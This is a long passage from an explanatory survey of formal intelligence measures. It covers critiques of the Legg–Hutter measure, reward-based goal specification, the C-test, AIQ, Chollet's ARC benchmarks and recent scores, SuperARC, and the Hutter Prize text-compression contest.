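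He also questioned giving simpler environments more weight. Solomonoff's theory favours short programs because it treats programs as answers, and Occam's razor favours short answers. He argued that programs in the Legg–Hutter measure are more like questions, and that longer ones are harder and should arguably count for more. The weights can't keep rising over an infinite list of environments, because their total must be finite, but the measure could exclude environments below some level of complexity. He also suggested giving each environment its own weighting of early and late rewards, because agents need longer to learn complex environments.

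Third, Hibbard used finite environments, arguing that the physical universe can hold only a finite amount of information. He considered environments that never return to the same state, and gave equal weight to those with the same number of states. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem, and it does not apply to Legg and Hutter's original formula because its weights are unequal.

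In 2011 Hibbard proposed a different measure, in which agents play a prediction game against competitors that try to evade them. An agent's score depends on how fast computing time grows for the competitors it defeats. In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard (2021) called the original way of measuring that growth "somewhat arbitrary" and offered several others.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, look for a universal Turing machine that isn't biased between reward and punishment. They allow rewards from −1 to 1 and pair each agent with a twin that treats rewards as punishments and vice versa. If the agent scores 0.3, its twin should score −0.3. Scores are symmetric in this way whenever each environment has the same complexity as its reward-reversed version. They build such a machine from an existing one by adding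 a bit to the front of every program to indicate whether to reverse the rewards. An agent that ignores rewards is its own twin, so it scores 0 on such a machine.

This requirement is reasonable, but it removes only one bias. The extra bit can go in front of programs for almost any machine, including one on which chess has the shortest program. Alexander and Hutter suggest that this dependence on the machine may be useful, since someone could measure chess ability by choosing such a machine. The formula then defines a family of measures, one for each machine, and users must choose among them.

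*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone using Solomonoff's theory adopt one "Schelling point" machine, an obvious choice on which people can converge, and run their preferred languages on it through interpreters. It argues that the choice then matters little, as long as the machines used in its proofs have short interpreters. A shared machine would also make Legg–Hutter scores comparable, but the seven-bit example shows that short interpreters alone don't make the choice harmless for agents. Leike and Hutter add that requiring a good machine to have a short translation to and from some reference machine still leaves people to choose the reference machine.

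### Weaker forms of optimality

Another reply is to drop the average over all environments and require only that an agent eventually do well in the one it is in. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) distinguishes two versions of this requirement. In the strong version, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible must shrink to zero. In the weak version, only the gap's average over time must shrink to zero, so the agent can keep trying experiments that lower its reward as long as they become rarer. For any reasonable way of discounting future rewards, no agent meets the strong standard in every computable environment, and no computable agent meets even the weak one.

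AIXI fails because it explores too little, and adding exploration helps. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, 2016) studies an agent that picks one environment at random, according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. If the agent has two buttons, it will eventually pick an environment in which the right button gives a high reward, and so will try that button. The expected gap between the agent's performance and the best possible performance shrinks to zero over time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends this method as a remedy for bad priors.

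*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that long-run optimality is the only remaining standard that is both objective and nontrivial. The standard is weak, because an agent that explores may fall into an inescapable trap and still count as optimal if it then does as well as any agent could inside the trap. It also cannot replace a score, because it only sorts agents into those that pass and those that fail. Every agent that people can actually run fails, so the standard cannot be used to determine which of two robots is more intelligent.

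### The measure as an ideal

Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition, not a test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence. No finite set of checks can prove that a sequence has no pattern, but mathematicians still find the definition useful and look for better checks. To estimate the score, Legg and Hutter suggest sampling environments and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable substitute such as Levin's Kt. Researchers later tried this approach in a test called AIQ.

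Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the measure in this looser way. They describe a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI, and say that their use of the score is "not literal". They also concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in ours. Counting only tasks of human interest would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so they offer the softer option of giving those tasks more weight. This is close to Hibbard's proposal, and it leaves people to decide which tasks are of interest.

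*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces Legg and Hutter's infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks, so that intelligence can be compared with energy use. The original formula ignores the resources an agent uses, and Legg and Hutter say outright that a gigantic table of precomputed answers would count as intelligent if it performed well. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares their definition with Pei Wang's, which treats adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources as the essence of intelligence. By that standard, AIXI is a poor model of an intelligent agent because it has unlimited computing power.

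### Can a reward stand for a goal?

The formula also assumes that a single number on each turn can express any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) traces this idea to Richard Sutton's claim that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of some reward, and examines the conditions preferences must meet for the claim to hold. One standard condition is that a person can rank any two outcomes or judge them equally good. Someone who cannot compare a successful career with a close friendship fails this condition, so no single number captures what they want.

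*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that adding up an agent's results across environments treats all environments as commensurable. An agent can make up for being worse at one kind of task by being better at another, at a rate fixed by the weights. People who think there are several distinct kinds of intelligence would reject that trade-off no matter which reference machine set the weights.

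Legg and Hutter let rewards depend on everything that has happened so far, which weakens a more technical objection, that rewards cannot express every task. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a proof that no Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current situation, can express certain tasks. For example, a robot's present position doesn't reveal whether it has kept to the direction it first chose. Legg and Hutter's environments can include such a task because the reward can also depend on the robot's earlier positions.

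*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's rewards with a utility function, which assigns a value to a whole history of actions and observations. The function must be continuous to guarantee that a best policy exists. Continuity roughly means that events in the very distant future make little difference to the value. Without it, a prize might, for example, grow towards some limit the longer an agent waits to collect it, but be worth nothing if the agent waits for ever. There is then no best policy, because an agent that collects the prize at any time would have done better by waiting longer.

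A utility function of this kind suits a designer who knows what the agent should want, but it is less useful for comparing agents with different aims. The Legg–Hutter measure scores all agents on the same aim, so it measures willingness to pursue rewards along with ability. On Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machine, a very capable agent that is indifferent to rewards scores 0, the same as an agent that does nothing.

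Legg and Hutter thought it slightly artificial to make reward part of the environment, since human pleasure and pain arise inside the person rather than coming from the universe. But if the agent controlled its own reward, it could set that reward to the maximum, which they compared to taking drugs. They thought a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent, but they left it out of the formula for simplicity.

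## Intelligence tests built from complexity: the C-test, AIQ and ARC

Legg and Hutter's formula covers infinitely many environments, with weights that no program can compute. A test for a child, a chimpanzee or a computer program needs a finite set of tasks that can be completed in limited time. Researchers have built several tests that keep part of the theory and can be run in practice. ARC, the best known, is based on the idea behind a formula but doesn't calculate it.

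### Letter series of known difficulty

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo introduced the C-test in 1998, almost a decade before Legg and Hutter published their measure. The C stands for comprehension. Like a page from an ordinary IQ test, it asks people to continue a series of letters. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give three examples:

| Series | Next letter | Complexity (k) |
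| --- | --- | --- |
| a, d, g, j | m | 9 |
| a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g | 12 |
| c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d | 14 |

The first series moves forward three letters at a time. The second alternates between two simpler series, one running backwards (a, z, y, x) and the other skipping every second letter (a, c, e, g).

The number k is Levin's Kt, the length of a program plus the logarithm of its running time. Writers of ordinary IQ tests learn how hard a question is by trying it on a sample of people, but in the C-test a computer generates the series and calculates k before anyone sees them.

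Many rules fit any series, even 2, 4, 6, 8, so Hernández-Orallo needed a reason to call one answer correct. He kept only series whose shortest explanation had no rival of similar complexity. Some rule continues a, d, g, j with a q, but it has to be much longer than "move forward three". The rule also had to account for every letter, without exceptions. These restrictions make the choice of reference machine matter less, because a rival that is far longer on one ordinary machine will probably be longer on another. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say they reduced both problems but did not completely solve them. The blog Bayesian Investor names the alphabet as the main cultural choice left in the test. Someone who had never learned the order of the letters would see no pattern in a, d, g, j.

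People who took the C-test solved fewer series as k rose, which is notable because k is calculated without any information about people. Their scores also correlated strongly with their scores on a conventional IQ test, but this is less surprising, since many IQ tests contain letter and number series.

But series that are hard for people can be very easy for a machine. Levin's search procedure finds a program in a number of steps roughly proportional to 2^k, which is about 16,000 for k = 14. Any modern computer does this in a fraction of a second if its programmer knows which small language the series come from.

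### A small program with an average IQ

Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, showed that a simple program could do well on a test designed for people. The program had about 960 lines of code and, according to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, a list of 25,143 words. It identified the type of each question from keywords such as "next", "number" and "sequence", then tried a few standard rules. For a number series, it checked for a constant difference or ratio, or another common pattern. It searched the word list to find two letters that end one word and begin another, such as "de" for "wide" and "dent".

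The program's average score on twelve IQ tests was 96, close to the human average of 100. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but only 59 and 60 on two others. It did worst on tests that relied on general knowledge and language.

These scores somewhat overstate the program's ability. Sanghi and Dowe rewrote most of the questions in a format it could read. When a question used pictures and offered n possible answers, they gave the program 1/n of a point, the average result of guessing. The program had no method for questions about directions, comparisons or the odd one out. Even so, the experiment shows that an IQ score means something different for a program than for a person. People who are good at number series tend to be good at many other kinds of reasoning, so a short test can indicate a wider range of abilities. The program's ability to continue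 a series such as 1, 2, 4, 8 is not connected to any other ability.

Dowe and the philosopher Alan Hájek had earlier suggested that a machine taking a conversation test should also be required to have a short, compressed representation of the subject. This would rule out machines that pass by looking up stored answers in a gigantic table. Sanghi and Dowe's program, however, is already short. Its limitation is that it covers a very small subject.

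Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had planned to give the C-test to machines. They write that the success of such a specialised program confirmed that the C-test could measure at most a part of intelligence. A person taking the test only watches a series and predicts how it continues, without having to plan or look for information.

### A test that can stop at any time

In their 2010 paper, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore moved to environments in which the agent acts. They wanted a test that would work for systems of any speed or ability, and that an examiner could stop at any time and still get an estimate of intelligence.

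They began by restricting the environments. Each one has to discriminate between agents, so it can't give the same reward whatever the agent does. It also has to respond quickly to the agent's actions. This excludes the "hells" from Leike and Hutter's proofs, where one wrong move makes all later actions irrelevant.

Environments must also be balanced, so that random behaviour earns zero reward on average. In one of their examples, a chimpanzee sees a ball in one of three cells and gets a banana for pressing the matching button. If it presses buttons at random, it still gets a banana a third of the time. An examiner could balance this environment by scoring a correct press as +1 and a wrong one as −1/2.

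The anytime test starts with a very simple environment and a short time limit. The next environment is more complex if the agent earns a positive score and simpler if it does badly. The time limit also grows as the test goes on. A quick, capable agent soon reaches complex environments, while a weak one stays among simple ones, where its score is more informative. Complex environments count for more than they do in Legg and Hutter's formula. This partly answers Hibbard's objection that the formula gives the most weight to the easiest environments.

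*Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (2011), by Javier Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and others, reports a trial of a simplified version on twenty people and a program. The players moved among a handful of connected cells while two other characters, one good and one evil, left rewards and penalties. The program used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much reward it expects each action to bring in each situation and corrects the table as rewards arrive. Q-learning is one of the simplest methods of learning from reward, yet it scored about as well as the people.

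The team blamed the test, mainly for sampling environments according to their complexity, and did not conclude that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. Simple environments rarely contain other intelligent agents, because the program for such an agent is long. People are good at dealing with other people and at reusing what they already know, but neither skill helped much in this test. The environments also had so few cells that a table could adequately represent them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues then proposed giving more weight to environments that contain other evolved agents. This makes sense if the aim is to measure what we normally mean by intelligence, but it means giving up the idea that program length alone should decide which environments matter.

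### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Joel Veness stayed closer to the original formula in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) estimates the formula's infinite sum by random sampling:

1. Write a program by choosing commands at random until the command that ends the program comes up. Long programs are therefore rarer than short ones.
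2. Use the program as an environment. On each turn it reads the agent's action and prints an observation and a reward. If it runs for too long, stop it and go on to the next turn.
3. Run the agent for a fixed number of turns and work out its average reward.
4. Repeat this for thousands of random programs and average the results.

AIQ doesn't require finding the shortest program for an environment, because every program that produces the environment adds to its chance of being drawn. In this respect, AIQ is closer to Solomonoff's coin flips than to the Legg–Hutter formula, which counts only the shortest program. Legg and Veness also reversed the rewards in half of the environments, so an agent that acts at random scores about zero.

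They tested a series of simple agents. Random behaviour scored lowest. An agent that ignored its observations and favoured whichever action had given the best rewards so far came second to last. Q-learning did better, and versions that also credited earlier actions for a later reward did better still. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, scored highest.

People who know these algorithms would expect this order, which is some evidence that the test works for small agents. MC-AIXI's first place is weaker evidence than it seems, because MC-AIXI approximates the agent that Hutter defined to maximise almost the same quantity the test measures.

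Several choices in AIQ are arbitrary. Legg and Veness wrote the environments in a version of BF, a minimal programming language in which each command is a single character. BF has no command for multiplication, so a program that multiplies is long and is rarely sampled. In Hibbard's preferred kind of language, with built-in arithmetic, such environments would be common. A higher number of turns favours agents that learn slowly but end up better, and the limit on running time excludes environments that need a lot of computation. No theorem determines the right settings, but a user can report them and check whether changing them alters the ranking.

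### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. He argued that tests should measure this efficiency rather than performance, because developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

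In his formula, the score for learning one task is essentially

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and Kolmogorov complexity supplies all three quantities. Suppose that the shortest program that does the task well has 1,000 bits. If someone already has the shortest program that handles the training examples, and needs 300 more bits to get from it to a full solution, the generalisation difficulty is 0.3. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training. Experience is the share that it could gain from the data it sees.

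If one system starts with 400 of the 1,000 bits and its data supply another 200, its score is 0.3 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 0.5. If another starts with 100 bits and learns the same task from data that supply 200, it scores 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 1. Both can now do the task, but the second scores higher because it started with less knowledge of it. The full formula averages such scores over many tasks, weighted by how much each task matters to the user.

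Unlike Solomonoff's prior, which favors short hypotheses, Chollet's definition of intelligence uses program length only to measure how much of a solution was new to the learner. Chollet also warned against equating intelligence with compression, because a program cut down to the minimum needed for past cases may have discarded information that becomes useful when conditions change.

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity. Measuring how much of a solution, in bits, evolution has put into a human brain would be even harder. Chollet therefore built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that holds priors and experience roughly constant.

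Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. One rule shifts every object one cell to the right. Another shrinks a large object and gives it the colour of some scattered dots. The puzzles assume only knowledge that people acquire very early, such as that objects hold together and that things can be counted. Each puzzle has a different rule, so practice on one should give little help with the next. A solver has two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

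An ARC score is the percentage of puzzles solved. It leaves out the denominator of Chollet's formula, so a system that has trained on a million similar puzzles gets the same credit for a correct answer as one that has seen none.

### Solving puzzles by compressing them

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) presented CompressARC, a program with almost no prior experience. It starts each puzzle with a new neural network of 76,000 parameters and trains it on that puzzle alone. Following the minimum description length principle, it looks for a short description of the whole puzzle, including the missing grid, where any content is allowed. If the hidden rule gives the shortest description of the known grids, the same description should fill in the missing one correctly.

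Searching through all possible programs would take far too long, so Liao and Gu fix most of the description in advance. A list of random numbers goes into the network, and the network gives probabilities for the colour of every cell. Two parts of the description then vary in length:

- the bits needed to say how the numbers differ from pure noise, which is where facts about the puzzle end up;
- the bits needed to correct the network's output so that it matches the known grids, at −log₂ p for each cell.

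Training lowers the total over 2,000 steps, which takes about 20 minutes per puzzle. In one puzzle, lines divide a grid into boxes, and each box needs a colour that depends on its direction from the centre. After 50 steps the network had copied the lines into its answer, and after 350 it had matched colours to directions. By the end, 14 of the 18 groups of input numbers carried no information. The other four included the positions of the lines and a table of which colour went with which direction, much as a person might describe the rule. This run was lucky, since in some repeats the network lost a group it needed and usually failed.

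CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the easier training puzzles. A conventional image network trained on one puzzle at a time solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of compression, because the two networks also have different designs. Liao and Gu built CompressARC to treat all colours, rotations and reflections alike, and gave it operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell. They used the training puzzles to guide this design. In Chollet's terms, CompressARC has very little experience but strong priors.

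It also doesn't minimise the full description length, because it counts the bits for the input numbers and the corrections but treats the length of the network's parameters as fixed. At 16 bits each, 76,000 parameters take about 1.2 million bits. Eight uncompressed grids of the maximum size, 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, take only about 24,000 bits, so the full description is about fifty times longer than a puzzle of that size. The results therefore support a narrower claim than the theory suggests, which is that penalising the information that passes through a well-designed network can be enough to find a rule from two or three examples.

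Other methods have done better on the same family of puzzles. Liao and Gu list a brute-force search through hand-written rules that solved 40%, though on a different, private set. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, reports that CompressARC solved about 4% of ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles from 2025. The foundation still gave the paper third place in its 2025 awards.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a 2026 system that searches for short symbolic programs without a neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds of computing time each. Because its hypotheses are readable programs, it fits description length more directly than CompressARC does. Its search relies on built-in pattern detectors, which are priors too.

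### Where ARC scores stand in late 2026

The highest scores have come from systems with far more experience. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 was designed to be harder for machines but still solvable by untrained people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Commercial models did not have to stay within the competition's computing limits. In December 2025, the best of them scored 37.6%, and a system that repeatedly refined a model's answers scored 54%, according to ARC Prize.

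A year later, ARC-AGI-2 is largely solved. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles in the results released on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games and doesn't tell the player the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, form a model of how the game works and plan. This brings ARC much closer to Legg and Hutter's environments. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people playing for the first time, so it directly measures one kind of efficiency. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score rose from 0.51% at launch to only 7.78% in July.

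By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% in another, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup uses an adapter from the model's developer that also preserves its earlier reasoning. The choice makes a large difference for other models as well:

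| Model | Standard setup | With developer's adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest standard score, 81.2%, but scores depend on the setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had found in July that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. Zeng and colleagues left the models unchanged but had them write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and plan with it. This raised scores on the public games to 99%.

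In ARC-AGI-3, the choice of software determines where the agent ends and the environment begins, a boundary that the theory of agents takes as given. A model that forgets its reasoning after every move is a different agent from the same model with a memory, so it makes little sense to ask which score belongs to "the model". The standard setup is fairer for comparing developers, but the adapter better shows what a working system can do.

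Compression may contribute to these results. ARC Prize's staff observed GPT-6 Astra turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of them. A player with a short, accurate model of a game can plan without trying every move. But this observation covers only one AI system, and nobody has yet shown that shorter models of a game lead to higher scores.

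How far the scores reflect efficient learning in Chollet's sense is also unclear. Counting actions measures the experience a system gets during a game but not what it learned in training. Liao and Gu note that language models trained on specially extended collections of puzzles dominated the earlier ARC contests. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a subtler kind of overfitting. Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, so its training data probably included similar puzzles. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argues that AI companies were by then tuning their systems to the test.

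Tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because the private puzzles were new to the systems that solved them, and the ARC-AGI-3 games required exploration. Current systems can clearly work out unfamiliar rules, but the scores don't measure how much prior knowledge they needed to do so, which Chollet wanted to control for. ARC Prize is preparing a fourth version, about inventing new ideas, for early 2027.

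### SuperARC

Despite its name, *SuperARC* has more in common with the C-test than with Chollet's puzzles. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, including the mathematician Hector Zenil, wanted a test for AI that doesn't depend on human questions or answers. They give language models sequences of increasing complexity and ask for the next terms, or for a program that generates the sequence. A program that captures the pattern earns the most credit, while one that simply prints the sequence earns little because it is no shorter than the data.

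This is an attractive way to distinguish finding a rule from copying, and it can always produce harder questions. In its 2025 version, *Can Complexity and Uncomputability Explain Intelligence?* reported that the leading language models did better than others on several tasks but fell far short of the theoretical ideal. Newer versions of a model often did worse than older ones. The researchers also presented a hybrid of neural and symbolic methods, based on the same theory, that outperformed specialised prediction models on a simplified problem. They concluded that further progress would require symbolic methods.

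This ideal relies on Zenil's method for estimating Kolmogorov complexity, which runs a huge number of very small computing machines and counts how often each short string comes out. If one in every 1,024 outputs is a given string, its estimated complexity is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. The method cuts longer strings into blocks and combines the blocks' estimates.

Paul Vitányi criticised this approach in *How Incomputable Is Kolmogorov Complexity?* (2020). The theorem that links frequency to complexity allows an error of a fixed number of bits, which can be larger than the whole complexity of the short strings the method is used on. The estimates still give a usable ranking of strings for one family of small machines, but another family could rank the same strings differently.

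The finding that newer models often do worse could mean that the developers' other tests miss a real weakness, as the group believes. It could equally mean that writing a short program for an arbitrary string is a narrow skill that developers had no reason to preserve. Deciding between these explanations would require testing whether SuperARC scores predict success at something else, as Hernández-Orallo did when he compared the C-test with IQ. The case for symbolic methods has also become harder to assess since 2025, because language models now routinely write and run programs as part of their reasoning. Zeng and colleagues' ARC-AGI-3 players did this, using a language model to supply both the hypotheses and the code.

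## The Hutter Prize and the Large Text Compression Benchmark

The Hutter Prize is a contest to store a fixed extract from Wikipedia in as few bytes as possible. It sets a single large task, while the tests above use many small ones. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, has funded the contest since 2006, and anyone can enter.

Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist, had set up the Large Text Compression Benchmark, a ranking of compression programs with no prize money, to encourage research on language. Jim Bowery had suggested Wikipedia as the test file for a possible prize. Hutter then put up 50,000 euros, and Bowery (2006) announced the contest in August 2006 in *Introducing the Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge*. He wrote that researchers now had an "objective and rigorously validated measure" of machine intelligence, because Hutter had proved that the shortest model of past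 observations also predicts new ones best.

That overstates the theory. Hutter's result concerns AIXI, which no program can compute and which is optimal only relative to a choice of reference machine. The result doesn't show that a program is more intelligent because it makes one file 1% smaller. Mahoney made a more specific argument about conversation.

### From compression to the Turing test

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Mahoney (2006) argues in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that a machine capable of ideal text compression would pass:

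1. What people say and write follows some probability distribution P, although nobody can write it down. "Recognize speech" is far more probable than "reckon eyes peach", which sounds almost the same.
2. The best code for text depends on exactly these probabilities, so an ideal compressor must have them.
3. A machine that has P can answer questions. The probability of answer a to question q is P(qa) / P(q), where qa is the question followed by the answer. If q has a probability of one in a million and qa one in four million, people give that answer a quarter of the time, and the machine can do the same.
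4. The machine's answers then have the same distribution as a person's, so the judge cannot tell them apart.

Mahoney assumes that the judge and the human contestant have the same distribution. He adds that dropping this assumption helps the machine, because a judge who expects people to differ will excuse small oddities.

The third step is sound, and chatbots now produce their answers in much the same way. The argument is weakest where it moves from ideal compression of everything people might say to better compression of Wikipedia. An encyclopedia contains little conversation, so a program could predict it very well and still be bad at small talk.

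Rare failures can also be hard to detect from total file size. Suppose the judge's most revealing questions depend on knowledge that matters at only 1,000 places in a gigabyte of text, and a program without that knowledge needs ten extra bits at each. Its compressed file would grow by 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, which is about a thousandth of the smallest improvement that now wins a prize.

The shortest description of one file need not be a model of language. In the prize's list of questions and answers, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, Hutter suggests that if the universe runs on simple, computable laws, a program of a few kilobytes might simulate it, find Wikipedia in it and print the file. No language model could compress the file as far, but the program would take impractically long to run and would give no usable estimate of how people answer questions.

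Mahoney accepts that the argument works in only one direction, because people pass the Turing test but cannot compress text efficiently. To restore a compressed file, they would have to repeat their numerical predictions exactly, and their brains are too noisy for that.

### The rules and the first award

Contestants now compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia from March 2006. The restored file must match the original exactly. Under the Hutter Prize rules, a program may use up to 10 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of disk, but no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip most neural networks are trained on. The time limit depends on the computer's speed and is about 49 hours on one of the organisers' test machines. Programs may not read any other file or use the internet. Winners must publish their source code, and each new entry must beat the record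 by at least 1%.

The score is the size of the compressor plus the size of a self-extracting archive, which contains the compressed text and the program that restores it. Because the decompressor is counted, a memorised copy of the file inside it adds a billion bytes to the score. Otherwise, someone could store the whole file there, submit an empty archive and score zero. Like the two-part code, the score includes both the model and whatever the model fails to predict.

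David Kinny, an early critic, dismissed Mahoney's argument as a "humungous lookup table" in disguise. Mahoney replied that such a table would take up several terabytes, and that the challenge was to replace it with something smaller. Dowe and Hájek had wanted to add much the same requirement to the Turing test.

The organisers count the compressor because an entrant could otherwise spend months computing the archive on a supercomputer, then submit a "compressor" that contains the result. Hutter prefers counting program sizes to using a hidden test set, because test texts can leak or closely resemble texts a program has memorised.

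The first award shows how the rule works in practice. The original contest used enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of the same copy. Mahoney's program paq8f had reduced it to 18,324,887 bytes, including the decompressor. In September 2006, Alexander Rhatushnyak's paq8hp5 reached 17,073,018. The award is the prize fund multiplied by the relative improvement:

50,000 × (18,324,887 − 17,073,018) / 18,324,887 = 50,000 × 6.83% ≈ 3,416 euros.

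Rhatushnyak had tuned the program to English. According to figures in the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, this made the decompressor about 139,000 bytes larger and the compressed text about 1,391,000 bytes smaller, a saving of about ten bytes for each byte added.

### A larger file

Mahoney originally wanted a gigabyte of text because a person takes in roughly that much language over a lifetime. Hutter preferred 100 megabytes so that more people could take part. In February 2020, Hutter increased the file size, the prize fund, and the time and memory limits tenfold. Bowery (2020) wrote in *Hutter Prize Goes Big* that one advantage of the contest over the Turing test is that it rewards small improvements, whereas a machine can only pass or fail the Turing test.

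Hutter expected improvements of at most about 1% a year. For several years he was roughly right.

| Program | Date | Total size in bytes | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| phda9 (starting point) | July 2019 | 116,673,681 | – |
| starlit | May 2021 | 115,352,938 | 1.1% |
| fast cmix | July 2023 | 114,156,155 | 1.0% |
| fx-cmix | February 2024 | 112,578,322 | 1.4% |
| fx2-cmix | September 2024 | 110,793,128 | 1.6% |
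| cmix-lex | June 2026 | 109,671,639 | 1.0% |
| cmix-obias | 19 July 2026 | 108,521,870 | 1.0% |
| fx2-cmix-T | 24 July 2026 | 100,424,672 | 7.5% |

The current record holder, fx2-cmix-T, won 37,300 euros. It reduced the record size by 8.10 million bytes, almost as much as the six previous winners combined (8.15 million).

The record works out to 0.80 bits per byte, which is within the range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character that Shannon estimated for people. This doesn't show that the program predicts text as well as a person, because about a quarter of enwik9 consists of tables, links and other markup, while Shannon's subjects guessed plain prose without capitals or punctuation. Mahoney wrote in 2006 that the contest could not have a pass mark until someone measured how well people predict this text.

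### What the winners learn

Most winning programs build on PAQ, a family of compressors that Mahoney started. As Mahoney describes it, PAQ has many models that independently predict the next bit. One might use the last few letters and another the last whole word. A neural network combines their predictions into one probability, which an arithmetic coder uses to write the compressed file.

The winning entries add many small improvements. For *fx2-cmix*, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll added simple language processing, rewrote Wikipedia's markup in a more predictable form and changed the order of the articles. *cmix-obias* combines fifteen changes that made its code 76% faster, and uses the time saved to run a larger LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step. It also includes a small pre-trained network that corrects the other predictions. This network's weights add 23,002 bytes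 to the score, so its corrections must save more than that to improve the result.

In *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) doubts that a better score means more intelligence. Nobody knows whether the winners are learning grammar, meaning or just Wikipedia's formatting, and a deep understanding of the text may take more bytes to encode than it saves. Suppose a routine for counting the items in a list takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, and saves two bits whenever a sentence announces "two types" and then names them. The routine makes up for its own size only if the file contains at least 4,000 such sentences. A fact that helps in only three places almost never saves as many bits as it takes to store. In a short file, frequent surface patterns therefore help compression more than rare knowledge does, and a longer file would shift the balance towards knowledge.

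Fraser also suspects that recent winners overfit enwik9, which the rules permit. Each trick must save more bytes than it adds to the program, but only on this file. For example, a good ordering of enwik9's articles doesn't help compress any other text. Hutter answers that the largest gains will come from programs that learn rules from the data, and that these programs will also compress other texts well. One could check this by running the winners, unchanged, on newer articles or novels.

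### The benchmark without a time limit

Mahoney's benchmark uses the same file and also counts the decompressor's size, but it offers no prize money. Speed and memory don't affect a program's rank, so researchers can enter programs that are too slow for the prize or need a GPU.

Bellard (2019) noted in *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks* that the best compressors at the time used neural networks mainly to combine predictions from hand-written models. In Bellard's program, nncp, a neural network makes the predictions itself. The program uses the prequential code, so the network starts untrained and learns as it compresses the text, and its trained weights don't count toward the score. The second version of nncp had 56 million parameters, which would take 112 megabytes at two bytes each, more than the whole compressed file. In March 2026, nncp still led Mahoney's *Large Text Compression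 Benchmark* with 107,261,318 bytes.

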